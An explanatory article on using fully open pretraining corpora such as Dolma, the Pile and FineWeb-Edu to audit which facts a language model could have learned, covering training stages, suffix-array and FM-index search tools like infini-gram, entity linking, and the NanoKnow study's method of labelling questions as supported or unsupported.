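# Using fully open pretraining corpora to audit what a language model could know

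## What an open training corpus makes it possible to ask

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one small piece at a time. It gets most of its factual knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest phase of training. In this phase, it repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in its pretraining corpus, a huge collection of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. Most developers keep this corpus private, but a few publish it along with the model. Researchers can then look up whether a fact was in the text, how often it appeared and in what words, and compare that record with the model's answers.

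### Stages of training

The pieces of text are tokens, which are whole words if the words are common and fragments if they are rare. Dolma, a corpus from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has 4.4 billion documents, 2.3 trillion words and 3.1 trillion tokens, or about four tokens for every three words (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, *Dolma*, 2024). The token count depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits the text. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating the Science of Language Models*, used a different tokenizer and got 2.7 trillion tokens from the same documents, so token counts from different projects are only roughly comparable.

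Groeneveld and colleagues used Dolma to train OLMo, Ai2's first fully open model. Their software joined the documents end to end, with a marker after each, and cut the stream into sequences of 2,048 tokens. At every position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. Each adjustment to OLMo used about four million tokens. The procedure doesn't file documents away or mark any sentence as a fact. Anything a model retains about a date or a name is stored as small changes spread across millions or billions of parameters.

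During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at a given point. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) presents a suite of models from the research group EleutherAI with 154 checkpoints each: one at the start, ten within the first 512 steps and one after every thousand steps. A researcher can compare two checkpoints to narrow down when a model acquired an answer, and read the batches of text it was trained on between them.

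Newer models go through several more stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical sequence. Pretraining uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining then uses 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering. Long-context extension uses another 50 or 100 billion tokens, including many long documents, so that the model can handle inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens. These stages produce a base model, which continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check.

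An audit has to account for midtraining and post-training as well as pretraining, because a fact missing from the pretraining data can enter during midtraining, and post-training can change whether a model outputs something the base model had learned.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

People can use a closed model only through its developer's products or programming interface. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, such as Qwen or Gemma, but its training data stay private. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) complain in *Apertus* that such releases often reveal little about the data beyond the number of tokens. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement reserves "fully open" for the small minority of models whose training data, code and weights are all public. Some releases fall in between. Groeneveld and colleagues mention MPT, whose developer described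 the make-up of its dataset without releasing it, and Falcon, whose developer released part of its dataset.

Even with a fully open model, the published corpus can differ from the text the model was trained on. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues released a 9-trillion-token pool of cleaned text and the 6-trillion-token training mix drawn from it. Only the mix can show what Olmo 3 trained on, and such a mix may repeat some documents. OLMo trained on a 2-trillion-token sample of Dolma, roughly three-quarters of the corpus. Pythia's corpus, the Pile, has 334 billion tokens, but the standard Pythia models processed about 300 billion, so Biderman and colleagues urge anyone counting things in the data to use their tool for rebuilding the exact training batches.

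Open corpora also pose practical problems for auditors. The Apertus team supplies its training data as scripts for reproducing it, so an auditor has to rebuild the data before searching it. Weber, Fu and colleagues (*RedPajama*, 2024) included a collection called Books3 in their corpus but later removed it over copyright, so anyone who downloads the corpus now gets less text than early users did. Records can also be wrong. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) leaves out the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model because of a possible mismatch between its checkpoints and the recorded order of its data.

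Open data and code also let researchers retrain a model on altered text to test whether a pattern in the text causes a pattern in the model's answers. Searching the corpus can show only that the two occur together. Biderman and colleagues took partly trained Pythia models and repeated the last 7% or 21% of training after changing most pronouns in the text to feminine ones. The retrained models showed less gender bias on a targeted benchmark.

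### The models and their corpora

The audits in the research literature use a small set of models. The last column of the table gives the corpus size, except for Apertus and Olmicro, where it gives the number of tokens used in pretraining.

| Models | Released | Parameters | Pretraining corpus | Amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2021 | 6 billion | The Pile | 334 billion tokens |
| Pythia | 2023 | Eight sizes, 70 million to 12 billion | The Pile | 334 billion tokens |
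| RedPajama-INCITE | 2023 | 3 and 7 billion | RedPajama-V1 | 1.2 trillion tokens |
| OLMo | 2024 | 1 and 7 billion | Dolma | About 3 trillion tokens |
| Apertus | September 2025 | 8 and 70 billion | Filtered public web data, 1,811 languages | 15 trillion tokens |
| nanochat | 2025 | 561 million, 1.9 and 2.2 billion | FineWeb-Edu (a subset) | 97 million documents |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | 7 and 32 billion | Dolma 3 Mix | About 6 trillion tokens |
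| Olmicro | 30 November 2026 | Five sizes, 275 million to 2.7 billion | Data released with the models | 423 billion to 5.07 trillion tokens, depending on model size |

*Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) describes the Pile as an English collection drawn from 22 sources, including Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg. Early studies of how the frequency of a fact affects recall relied on GPT-J, which has few intermediate checkpoints. Pythia provided more. The models in its first set all trained on the same text in the same order, so a difference between the 70-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter models is due to size. A second set of eight models trained on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed, which lets researchers study the effect of repetition.

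RedPajama-V1 was an attempt to rebuild the training data of Meta's LLaMA from the short descriptions Meta had published. Weber and colleagues then trained the INCITE models on it, the smaller on 800 billion tokens and the larger on about a trillion. The larger one scored below LLaMA-7B, which they attribute partly to numerical precision on older hardware and partly to details the descriptions may have left out. A corpus rebuilt from a description is a reasonable stand-in for the original, but auditing LLaMA against RedPajama would mean checking it against text other than its actual training data.

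Ai2 has extended its series several times. Ai2's *OLMo 2* models have up to 32 billion parameters, and in March Ai2 (2026) added Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter family with a different architecture. The most recent addition, Olmicro, comes with 1,707 checkpoints from pretraining, midtraining and long-context extension. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents it as a modern counterpart to Pythia, whose largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Olmicro's largest model has 2.7 billion parameters, far fewer than Pythia's largest.

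nanochat, by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, is small enough for individuals to train, and several people have published their own versions. Apertus, from Swiss public institutions, reached version 1.5 in July 2026 and is still fully open, according to Public AI, a nonprofit that hosts it. Its developers trained it with the Goldfish objective, a method that strongly suppresses word-for-word recall. In their tests, it did so even for passages the model had processed 128 times. Apertus's failure to recite a text is therefore no evidence that the text was missing from its training data.

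### Three ways to be wrong and three ways to be right

Suppose someone asks a model what year the lighthouse on Tarn Skerry (an invented example) entered service, and it answers 1879 when the correct year is 1884.

Perhaps no document in the training data gave the year. The model had text about many other lighthouses, and 1879 is the sort of year that fits. Or perhaps one local-history page did give the date and training included that page, but a single pass left too faint a trace to be of any use. Then the fact was there and the model did not learn it. It is also possible that the model did learn it. Given the opening words of the sentence on the local-history page, it continues with 1884, yet a direct question brings out 1879. (A nuisance case sits alongside these: some web page has the year wrong, and the model repeats the error faithfully.)

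If the model's answer is 1884, it may have recalled the date from a page that states it. It may instead have inferred the date from two pages, one stating that the lighthouse opened in the same summer as the island's telegraph station and another dating the station to 1884. Or it may have guessed correctly, since many lighthouses date from the 1880s.

The model's outputs distinguish few of these cases, since all three kinds of wrong answer can be the same four-digit year. Rephrasing the question can help. If some phrasing that does not give away the date reliably produces 1884, the model had learned it. If no phrasing works, the fact may have been absent from the corpus, present but not learned, or learned but retrievable only with a phrasing that nobody tried. Asking the question fifty times exposes some lucky guesses, because guesses tend to scatter over neighboring years, but a model that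 strongly favors one year will repeat it even when guessing. Recall and inference are even harder to tell apart, because a model that is asked for its reasoning can write a plausible derivation of a date it simply recalled.

Searching the corpus settles part of this. If a thorough search finds no statement of the year, a right answer did not come from recall, and the obvious explanation for a wrong answer is that the year was missing from the training text. If the search finds the local-history page in the text that the model trained on, missing text does not explain a wrong answer, but the model may still not have learned what was on the page. To find out whether it did, researchers need varied prompts, earlier checkpoints or measurements of the network's internal activity.

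In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) made this division for 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set built from real Google searches. They searched FineWeb-Edu for documents that answer the questions and found at least one for 66.2% of them, which they call supported; the rest are unsupported. With no documents supplied, the 1.9-billion-parameter nanochat model answered 19.6% of the supported questions correctly and 0.8% of the unsupported ones. By these figures, about three in five of its wrong answers were to questions whose answers were in the corpus. However, Gu and colleagues searched the whole corpus rather than a log of what each model had processed, so the documents that answer a supported question may not have been included in a given model's training.

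Their next test helps distinguish not learning a fact from not producing it. When they gave the model a passage of about 200 words from the corpus that contained the answer, its score on supported questions rose to 46.8%. It still missed more than half the questions with the answer in the prompt, so some of its failures without the passage may have little to do with knowledge. The 561-million-parameter versions scored under 0.5% without the passage and between 2% and 3% with it. Gu and colleagues may be right to suggest that a model this small lacks the capacity to memorize, but a model that can hardly copy an answer out of a paragraph would fail these questions whatever it had memorized.

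### Hallucination, calibration and what depends on the cause

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported. If the correct answer is 1884, a model that answers "1879" without hedging is hallucinating, whatever caused the error. A model that answers "1884" by luck is also hallucinating, because it had no basis for the answer, but a test that only checks answers against a key won't detect this.

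A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Because calibration is a property of many answers, a model that wrongly answers 1879 to the lighthouse question with 10% confidence may still be well calibrated. If a model is right nine times in ten but reports 60% confidence, it is accurate but poorly calibrated.

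Neither term specifies why the model gave a false answer, and judgments of honesty depend on the reason. Calling a false answer dishonest assumes that the model had the true one available. If no training document gave the lighthouse's date, the model lacked the information and answered "1879" with too much confidence. If the model answers "1884" in one setting and "I don't know" in another, the inconsistency is worth investigating, even though the cause may turn out to be a clumsy prompt.

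How to make a model more reliable depends on why it gets a fact wrong. More training on the same corpus will not teach it a fact that the corpus neither states nor implies, and better prompting can help only if the model has learned the fact. Supplying a document that contains the fact helps in either case, as the nanochat scores suggest, provided the model can read it well enough. Ai2 reports that outside researchers have used its open models and data to find more consequential gaps, in medical knowledge.

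A benchmark score gives a model that worked a problem out the same credit as one that trained on the problem and its solution. Ettinger and colleagues describe how this affects research on reinforcement learning, much of which starts from open-weight models with undisclosed training data. If the test problems were in a model's midtraining data, rewards unrelated to correctness can raise its score as much as rewards for correct answers. To study reinforcement learning without this problem, they released a reinforcement-learning dataset after removing its overlaps with Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining text.

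## Counting words and phrases in trillions of tokens

An audit starts by counting how many times a name, a phrase or a pair of names appears in the training text. Reading the whole text for every count is too slow. A disk that reads a gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes per terabyte, recent corpora contain tens of terabytes, and an audit may involve thousands of phrases. Researchers therefore either build an index, a lookup structure prepared in advance, or search for all their phrases in a single pass.

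### A suffix array built by hand

Many of these searches use an index called a suffix array. For example, the corpus "the lamp went out and the keeper lit the lamp" has ten tokens if each word counts as one token. A suffix is everything from a given token to the end of the corpus, so this corpus has ten suffixes. The table lists them in alphabetical order.

| Row | Starts at token | Suffix | Token just before it |
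|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | and the keeper lit the lamp | out |
| 2 | 7 | keeper lit the lamp | the |
| 3 | 10 | lamp | the |
| 4 | 2 | lamp went out and the keeper lit the lamp | the |
| 5 | 8 | lit the lamp | keeper |
| 6 | 4 | out and the keeper lit the lamp | went |
| 7 | 6 | the keeper lit the lamp | and |
| 8 | 9 | the lamp | lit |
| 9 | 1 | the lamp went out and the keeper lit the lamp | (start of text) |
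| 10 | 3 | went out and the keeper lit the lamp | lamp |

The suffix array is just the second column: 5, 7, 10, 2, 8, 4, 6, 9, 1, 3. A program doesn't need to store the suffixes themselves, because it can read any of them from the text by starting at the listed token. (The last column matters only for infini-gram mini, below.)

Sorting puts all the suffixes that begin with the same words next to each other, so every occurrence of "the lamp" lies in one block of rows. To find the top of the block, the program starts in the middle of the table, at row 5. That row begins with "lit", which comes before "the", so the program can ignore rows 1 to 5. It then checks the middle of the remaining rows, row 8, and finds "the lamp". Row 7 begins with "the keeper", which comes before "the lamp", so the block starts at row 8. A similar search for the bottom of the block finds that row 9 matches and row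 10 does not. The phrase therefore occurs twice, and the array gives its positions as tokens 9 and 1.

This is binary search, in which each look rules out about half of the remaining rows. Finding one end of the block in a corpus of N tokens therefore takes about log₂ N looks, or 3 to 4 for ten tokens, 20 for a million and 40 for a trillion. A very common phrase takes no longer to count than a rare one because the program finds only the two ends of the block.

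### Infini-gram

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built suffix arrays, which can be used to count phrases of any length, for Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4, a collection of cleaned web pages. Together these corpora contain about 5 trillion tokens. The older way to count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens, was to list every one in a table with its count. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a table of five-token runs would take up 28 terabytes and couldn't be used to count six-token phrases.

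Infini-gram stores each token as a two-byte number and each entry of the suffix array in five bytes, so the index takes seven bytes per token. For RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens, that is about 10 terabytes. Liu and colleagues built the array in about two days on one machine with 128 processors and a terabyte of memory. Searching needs far less hardware, because the index can stay on disk. In the doctoral thesis *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data*, Liu (2025) estimates that a search takes about 40 steps, each with one disk read from the array and one from the text. On RedPajama a count takes about 20 milliseconds, whether the phrase has five tokens or a thousand, because fetching data from the disk takes most of that time and one read brings in far more text than a comparison needs.

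The program must hold the text in memory while sorting, so Liu and colleagues split large corpora into parts, index each part and add up the counts. An auditor can likewise keep a separate index for each stage of training and add up the counts, or subtract a subset's counts from those of the whole corpus. This works only if all the indexes use the same tokenizer.

Combined queries are the most useful feature for questions about facts. An auditor looking for pages that might date the lighthouse on Tarn Skerry can search for documents containing "Tarn Skerry" AND ("1884" OR "eighteen eighty-four"). The suffix array gives the position of every match, and a small extra file records where each document begins, so the program can identify the documents that match the whole query. Infini-gram also provides the search for OLMoTrace, a tool that links a model's output to matching training text.

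### Infini-gram mini

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the suffix array with the FM-index, a related, compressed index that biologists use to search genomes. An FM-index stores the last column of the table above in place of the text, and the program searches for a phrase from its last word to its first. To count "the lamp", it starts with "lamp", which begins rows 3 and 4. The last column has "the" in both rows, so the phrase occurs twice.

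The program can then step back another word. The two occurrences of "the" before "lamp" are the second and third in the last column, reading down. They correspond to the second and third rows that begin with "the", which are rows 8 and 9, because the first and last columns both list the occurrences in the order of the words that follow them. The last column of rows 8 and 9 shows what comes before "the lamp". By repeating this step, the program can rebuild any stretch of the text, so it doesn't need a separate copy.

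Infini-gram mini works on bytes (roughly, single characters) instead of tokens. It gives frequent characters shorter codes and keeps only every 32nd entry of the suffix array, computing the others as needed during a search. The index is 0.44 times the size of the text. Xu and colleagues indexed 45.6 terabytes: the Pile, a filtered web corpus called DCLM-baseline and three snapshots of Common Crawl from early 2025. Indexing took 50 days on one machine and would take 19 hours on 75. Liu's thesis brings the total to 83 terabytes.

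For the Pile, infini-gram mini's index is between four and five times smaller than infini-gram's. It takes up 0.59 terabytes, while infini-gram's would take about 2.7, at seven bytes for each of 380 billion tokens. Xu and colleagues put infini-gram's index at six times the size of the text, which makes their own, infini-gram mini, look about 14 times smaller. That ratio applies to a suffix array over single bytes, which stores one byte of text and five bytes for each entry. Infini-gram indexes tokens, which cover between three and four bytes each, so its index is closer to twice the size of the text.

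Infini-gram mini is slower than infini-gram. In Liu's comparison on the Pile, infini-gram took 13 or 14 milliseconds whatever the length of the phrase. Infini-gram mini took 106 milliseconds for 10 bytes and 696 for 100, because it processes the phrase one character at a time. On DCLM-baseline, it took 25 seconds to search for a 1,000-byte passage. A more serious limitation for auditing facts is that infini-gram mini can't practically search for two terms together, because it would have to work out the position of every match for each term, and each position takes many steps to find. It is better suited to finding long passages, such as leaked test questions, than to checking whether a lighthouse and a date appear on the same page.

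### Whole documents and training sequences

In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) took the more conventional approach of loading corpora into Elasticsearch, a commercial search engine built on an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. Elasticsearch can count the documents that mention a phrase or a combination of phrases. A page that repeats a name fifty times adds one to that count but fifty to infini-gram's.

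For questions about a whole corpus, such as which ten-token run is most common, Elazar and colleagues read through all the text and keep a running tally. Memory can't hold a separate counter for every run, so some runs share one, and the reported counts for the most common runs can be too high but never too low. The most common run in the Pile is a row of ten dashes. They applied the two methods to ten corpora totaling 35 terabytes and found that more than 60% of the Pile's documents are duplicates, mainly because its creators deliberately repeated some sources. About half of RedPajama's documents are also duplicates. A count of 40 may therefore come from one page copied 40 times, so counts show fairly well how often the model trained on the words but are a poor guide to how many independent pages state something.

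All these tools count over a finished corpus, so they can't show how often a name had appeared by a particular checkpoint. They also treat each document as a whole, though training software cuts long documents into sequences. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, needed counts for eight checkpoints of OLMo, the earliest after 41 billion tokens and the last after 2 trillion. They wrote a tool called batch search, which goes through the exact sequences the model trained on, in order, and records every appearance of listed terms. It counts two terms as co-occurring if they appear in the same sequence. Searching about 2 trillion tokens for about 10,000 terms took about a day on 900 processors. Batch search builds no index, so a new list of terms requires another pass through the data.

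Merullo and colleagues then checked their final counts against those from What's In My Big Data. When they plotted batch counts against whole-document counts for pairs of terms, the points fell close to a line with a slope of 0.94, and the correlation was 0.99. At that slope, 100 co-occurrences counted by document correspond to about 94 counted by training sequence. They attribute the gap to the length of documents. If a long report names a company on its first page and the company's chief executive on its last, the two names may never appear in the same training sequence.

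That is close enough for Merullo and colleagues to use whole-document counts for GPT-J, whose exact batches they did not have. It is less reassuring for rare facts, because a pair of names that share only one long document has a whole-document count of 1 but may have a batch count of 0, and a slope fitted across thousands of pairs would not reveal this. Batch counts can also be too high, because a sequence may contain the end of one document and the start of an unrelated one, so two names can co-occur by accident.

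The table compares the four tools. Building times and speeds come from different machines, so only large differences mean much.

| | Infini-gram | Infini-gram mini | What's In My Big Data | Batch search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text covered | 5 trillion tokens | 45.6 TB | 35 TB | About 2 trillion tokens |
| Index size, relative to the text | About 2 times | 0.44 times | About 2 times | No index |
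| Building time | 2 days on one machine for 1.4 trillion tokens | 50 days on one machine | A few days for a large corpus | None |
| Time for a search | About 20 milliseconds | From under 0.1 to 25 seconds | Not reported | About a day for 10,000 terms |
| Two terms together | Yes, by document | Impractical | Yes, by document | Yes, by training sequence |
| Counts at each checkpoint | No | No | No | Yes |

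### What an exact search misses

All four tools match strings of characters or tokens, not meanings. A search for "Tarn Skerry lighthouse entered service in 1884" misses a page that has "the light on Tarn Skerry first shone in 1884". Searching for the name and the year separately finds that page, but misses one that gives the opening date as two years after the great storm of 1882. That search also finds a French page that keeps the name and the year, but not a Russian page that spells the name in Cyrillic letters.

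Small differences in form also matter. Infini-gram mini is case-sensitive, so "TARN SKERRY" in a headline needs its own search. Elazar and colleagues found no exact document matches between S2ORC, a collection of scientific papers, and peS2o, a cleaned version of it, because the cleaning changed the formatting.

OR queries can cover spelling variants and alternative names if the auditor thinks of them, but each added term can bring in false matches. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) took alternative names from Wikidata, which lists "us" for the United States. Counting "us" would have added every sentence containing the pronoun, so they had GPT-4.1 filter out ambiguous names before counting.

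Another problem with infini-gram is that it converts a query to tokens before looking it up. Many tokenizers use one token for a word after a space and a different one for the same word at the start of a line, so a search for one form can miss the other. If "lighthouse" is a single token, a search for "light" won't find it. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation, the results include the query's tokens, so a user can see how the software divided the phrase. Each tokenizer also needs its own index, so Liu and colleagues indexed the Pile once for Llama 2 and again for GPT-J. Searching by bytes avoids these problems but overcounts, because a search for "light" also finds "slight" and a search for "1884" also finds phone numbers containing those digits.

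### What an index costs

Mozafari and colleagues used infini-gram to index the data from Olmo 3's pretraining, midtraining and long-context extension, so they could compare how often names appear in it with the model's ratings of their popularity. The data came to 7.4 trillion tokens, or about 27 terabytes. Indexing took seven days on 16 machines, each with 380 processor cores and 760 gigabytes of memory. The index takes up about 50 terabytes, and the project needed about 100 terabytes in total, including the original text, copies of Wikidata and other files.

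If every core was busy throughout, that is about a million core-hours. Elazar and colleagues priced a 224-processor machine at $9.46 an hour on Google's cloud, and at that rate the job would cost roughly $43,000 before storage. It may be possible to do it for much less. At the speed Liu and colleagues reported for RedPajama, one 128-processor machine would sort 7.4 trillion tokens in about 11 days for under $2,000, although their figure covers only building the suffix array. At the average speed Xu and colleagues reported, Infini-gram mini would need about 30 days on one machine and 12 terabytes of disk, but it would not support combined queries.

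A university group with a computing cluster can therefore audit Olmo 3 in full, as Mozafari and colleagues did from Innsbruck, but few individuals could. Storage is a continuing expense because the index has to stay on fast disks for as long as anyone wants to search it. Smaller corpora are much easier to audit. The Pile's 2.7-terabyte index fits on a single drive, so one person can search Pythia's training text at home. Simple tallies are also cheap. Elazar and colleagues estimate that all their analyses of C4 cost $443, not counting the hosting of the search engine.

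People without this equipment can use indexes that others host. Liu and colleagues offer free searches of Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4 through a web page and a programming interface, which had answered more than 800 million queries by October 2025, according to Liu's thesis.

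## Deciding whether the corpus contains a fact

Suppose an auditor is checking whether a corpus contains the fact that the Tarn Skerry lighthouse opened in 1884, and a search finds "Tarn Skerry" and "1884" on the same page. The page may give the year the lighthouse opened, or it may describe a shipwreck. Before labeling the fact as present, the auditor has to check that the page is about the right place and gives 1884 as the opening date. The auditor must then find out whether the model trained on that page.

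### Which Buffalo?

Writers use several names for the same thing, and some of those names also refer to other things. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) gives the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team. Wikipedia's article on the quarterback Josh Allen also calls them "Buffalo", "the Bills" and "the team", and elsewhere uses "Buffalo" for the city. A search for the full name misses many mentions of the team, while a search for "Buffalo" also returns passages about the city and the animal.

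Entity linking is the usual remedy. A program finds each name in a text, lists the things the name could refer to, and uses the surrounding words to choose one. It then tags the name with that thing's identifier in a database such as Wikidata, so an auditor can search for the identifier instead of the name.

Gottesman and colleagues tagged all of English Wikipedia this way, using three kinds of evidence. Hyperlinks are the most reliable because editors add them by hand, but Wikipedia's style guide recommends linking only the first mention in an article. An entity linker called ReFinED finds many of the later mentions. The third is coreference resolution, which groups expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "Buffalo Bills", "the team" and "their". If a hyperlink or ReFinED has identified one expression in a group, the others can be given the same identifier. The three methods together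 produced 400 million tagged mentions of 7.3 million entities in a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens. Entity linking and coreference resolution took five days on eight high-end graphics processors.

This index was compared with string matching on 1,000 entities, with Gemini 2.5 Flash judging up to 100 passages per entity from each method. The index found more correct passages for 66% to 80% of the entities, depending on the kind of string matching. At least 97% of the index's results were correct even when it returned many, compared with 84% for case-sensitive string matching on the full name and 27% for string matching that ignored case and included aliases.

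Adding aliases made string matching worse overall. For example, Wikidata's aliases for Buffalo, New York, include "City of Light" and "The Queen City", which are also nicknames for other cities.

The comparison can't show how much coreference resolution helps, because Gottesman and colleagues instructed Gemini to accept a passage only if it contained the entity's name or a standard part of it. A passage that referred to the entity only as "the team" would not count. Removing coreference resolution barely changed the results, as one would expect under that rule. The researchers also checked 112 mentions by hand and found three errors. In one, the linker had tagged "March Ahead", the theme of a political movement in Bangladesh, as the 1929 musical *Happy End*, with a confidence of 0.93.

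Most text in an ordinary training corpus has no Wikipedia hyperlinks, so an auditor of Dolma or the Pile would have to rely mainly on the entity linker. Linkers also choose from a list of known entities. If Tarn Skerry isn't on the list, the linker will leave it untagged or tag it as somewhere else. Obscure places are the most likely to be missing from the list.

### Two names in one document

Tagging the lighthouse and the year doesn't check whether the text states the relation between them. Many studies skip this check and count the documents in which the subject and object of a fact both appear. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) did this for quiz questions. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The method relies on an earlier finding that text containing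 both names often states the relation too. It is fast enough for large corpora. Linking names to entities in 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on one machine with 128 processor cores.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer contain the fact that connects them. They took 300 trivia questions from TriviaQA and read one randomly chosen matching document for each. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained something relevant but not enough, and the remaining 40% were no help. For example, one question asks which New York building by a named architect was the world's tallest brick building in 1930, but a document may name the architect and the Chrysler Building without mentioning brick or height.

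The method's reported precision is about 60% if partly relevant documents are included, but the lower figure of 33% is more appropriate for deciding whether the corpus states a fact. At that rate, a single document has a one-in-three chance of answering the question. With ten documents, the chance that at least one answers it would be 98% if they were independent. In practice they are not, since ten pages about an architect may all leave out the same detail. Co-occurrence counts are therefore useful for ranking questions by how much related text the corpus has, but they are weak evidence that it states a particular rare fact.

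Counts based on entity linking are also poor evidence that a fact is absent. Kandpal and colleagues discarded every question with a count of zero because they thought a linking error was the likely cause. That was reasonable for a study of how accuracy rises with frequency, but it left them with no questions whose answers were missing from the corpus.

### NanoKnow's three steps

Gu and colleagues wanted both kinds of question, so they added a step in which a language model reads the text. Besides the Natural Questions items, they used 10,570 questions from SQuAD, a reading test whose answers are phrases from Wikipedia passages. They looked for each answer in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages.

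The first step is a ranked search. BM25, a standard formula in search engines, scores a document higher if it contains more of the query's words, particularly rare ones. For each question, Gu and colleagues kept the 100 highest-scoring documents.

In the second step, a program looks for the answer in those documents, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces. It found a match for 73.9% of the Natural Questions items and 78.9% of the SQuAD items. Some matches are accidental, because an answer such as a year or a common surname can appear in a document that doesn't state the fact.

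The third step removes accidental matches. The program gives Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, the 256 words on either side of the answer and instructs it to accept only text that directly answers the question. After this step, 70.9% of SQuAD items and 66.2% of Natural Questions items were still supported. About one in ten of the questions that had passed the string match failed this check.

To check the unsupported labels, Gu and colleagues asked the 1.9-billion-parameter nanochat model those questions without giving it any documents. It almost never answered correctly, getting 0.8% right on Natural Questions and 1.5% on SQuAD, compared with 19.6% and 11.4% on the supported questions.

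Some questions labeled unsupported may still have answers in the corpus that the search missed. If the model gets those questions right as often as the supported ones, its score on unsupported questions is consistent with up to 4% of the unsupported labels being wrong for Natural Questions (a score of 0.8 on unsupported questions divided by 19.6 on supported ones) and up to 13% for SQuAD. The true share could be higher, because the answers a search misses are probably rarer than average and the model would get fewer of those questions right.

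The answer's wording can also affect the label. For example, Natural Questions accepts "December 1972" as an answer, but a page with "Dec. 1972" would not match it. Long answers are less likely to appear word for word, so the unsupported group may contain more of them. On SQuAD, Gu and colleagues gave the 1.9-billion-parameter model the original Wikipedia passage, and it scored 67.2% on supported questions and 55.4% on unsupported ones by exact match. When a language model graded the answers and could accept other wordings, the gap shrank from 12 points to 5. They take the gap as a sign that knowledge from training helps a model use a passage, but some of the gap may be due to the form of the answers.

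NanoKnow also counts the verified documents for each question and sorts the questions into four groups.

| Group | Verified documents per question |
|---|---|
| Rare | 1–5 |
| Low | 6–20 |
| Medium | 21–50 |
| High | 51 or more |

Most supported questions are in the rare and low groups. For the two larger sizes of nanochat, accuracy without documents more than doubles from the rare group to the high group. The 561-million-parameter models show no such rise.

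The search returns only 100 documents per question, so no count can exceed 100, and a fact stated in 200 documents can land in the same high group as one stated in 20,000. The cap can also lower the count for a question whose words are common, because the top 100 may be mostly pages on related subjects, with hundreds of pages that answer the question ranked below them. A count of 3 means that three of the top 100 documents passed, and the corpus may contain many more that would pass.

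### What a training run read

A fact in the released corpus may still be missing from the part a given model was trained on. The nanochat models, for example, differ greatly in how much of FineWeb-Edu they used.

The release has about 1,820 files (shards). According to a copy of nanochat's training script hosted by the cloud company Hyperstack, each shard has about 250 million characters and each token covers about 4.8 characters. The 561-million-parameter model needs 11.2 billion tokens, or about 216 shards. The same arithmetic converts the larger models' token counts into shard estimates. *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025) reports 38 billion training tokens for the 1.9-billion-parameter model, and the model card for *nanochat-d34-finetuned*, one of the versions Gu and colleagues tested, gives 88.7 billion for its base model.

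| Parameters | Checkpoints in NanoKnow | Pretraining tokens | Approximate share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 561 million | 3 | 11.2 billion | 12% |
| 1.9 billion | 2 | 38 billion | 40% |
| 2.2 billion | 3 | 88.7 billion | 93% |

These shares assume that every version followed the standard recipe for its size and that no text was repeated. Karpathy warns that the software reuses shards if the user hasn't downloaded enough of them, which would lower the share.

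The corpus is shuffled, so a fact stated in only one document had about a 12% chance of being in the smallest model's training data. With five documents, the chance that at least one was included is 47%. Based on NanoKnow's counts, the smallest models probably never trained on the answers to more than half of the "rare" supported questions. For the 1.9-billion-parameter models, the chances are 40% with one document and 92% with five.

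This complicates comparisons between the two larger sizes, since the 2.2-billion-parameter model trained on more than twice as much text as the 1.9-billion one. It does not explain why the smallest models did so badly, because they also failed on common facts. A fact with 51 verified documents should have appeared about six times in the text they trained on.

An auditor can partly fix this with NanoKnow's records. Each document's identifier includes its shard number, so an auditor who knows which shards a training run used can discard documents from other shards and relabel the questions.

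An audit also needs to search the data from later stages of training. Willison (2025), a software developer who described nanochat at its release, lists 568,000 midtraining examples, including 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the auxiliary training set of MMLU. Fine-tuning adds another 21,400 examples, some of them from science exams. These datasets may contain the answer to a question even if FineWeb-Edu does not. They are tiny compared with the pretraining corpus, so searching them takes little compute.

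Repetition creates the opposite problem, because a model may train on one document several times. The Pile includes its copy of Wikipedia three times. Gottesman and colleagues trained models on their tagged Wikipedia for one, two, four or six passes, so a fact found in a single passage could have appeared in training between one and six times, depending on the model.

Their records are detailed enough to trace this. They cut Wikipedia into chunks that never mix two articles or split a tagged name, and every chunk can be matched to the training step that used it. This let them test their 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. For each interval, they counted the chunks that contained both a question's subject and its answer, then noted which facts the model had gained or lost.

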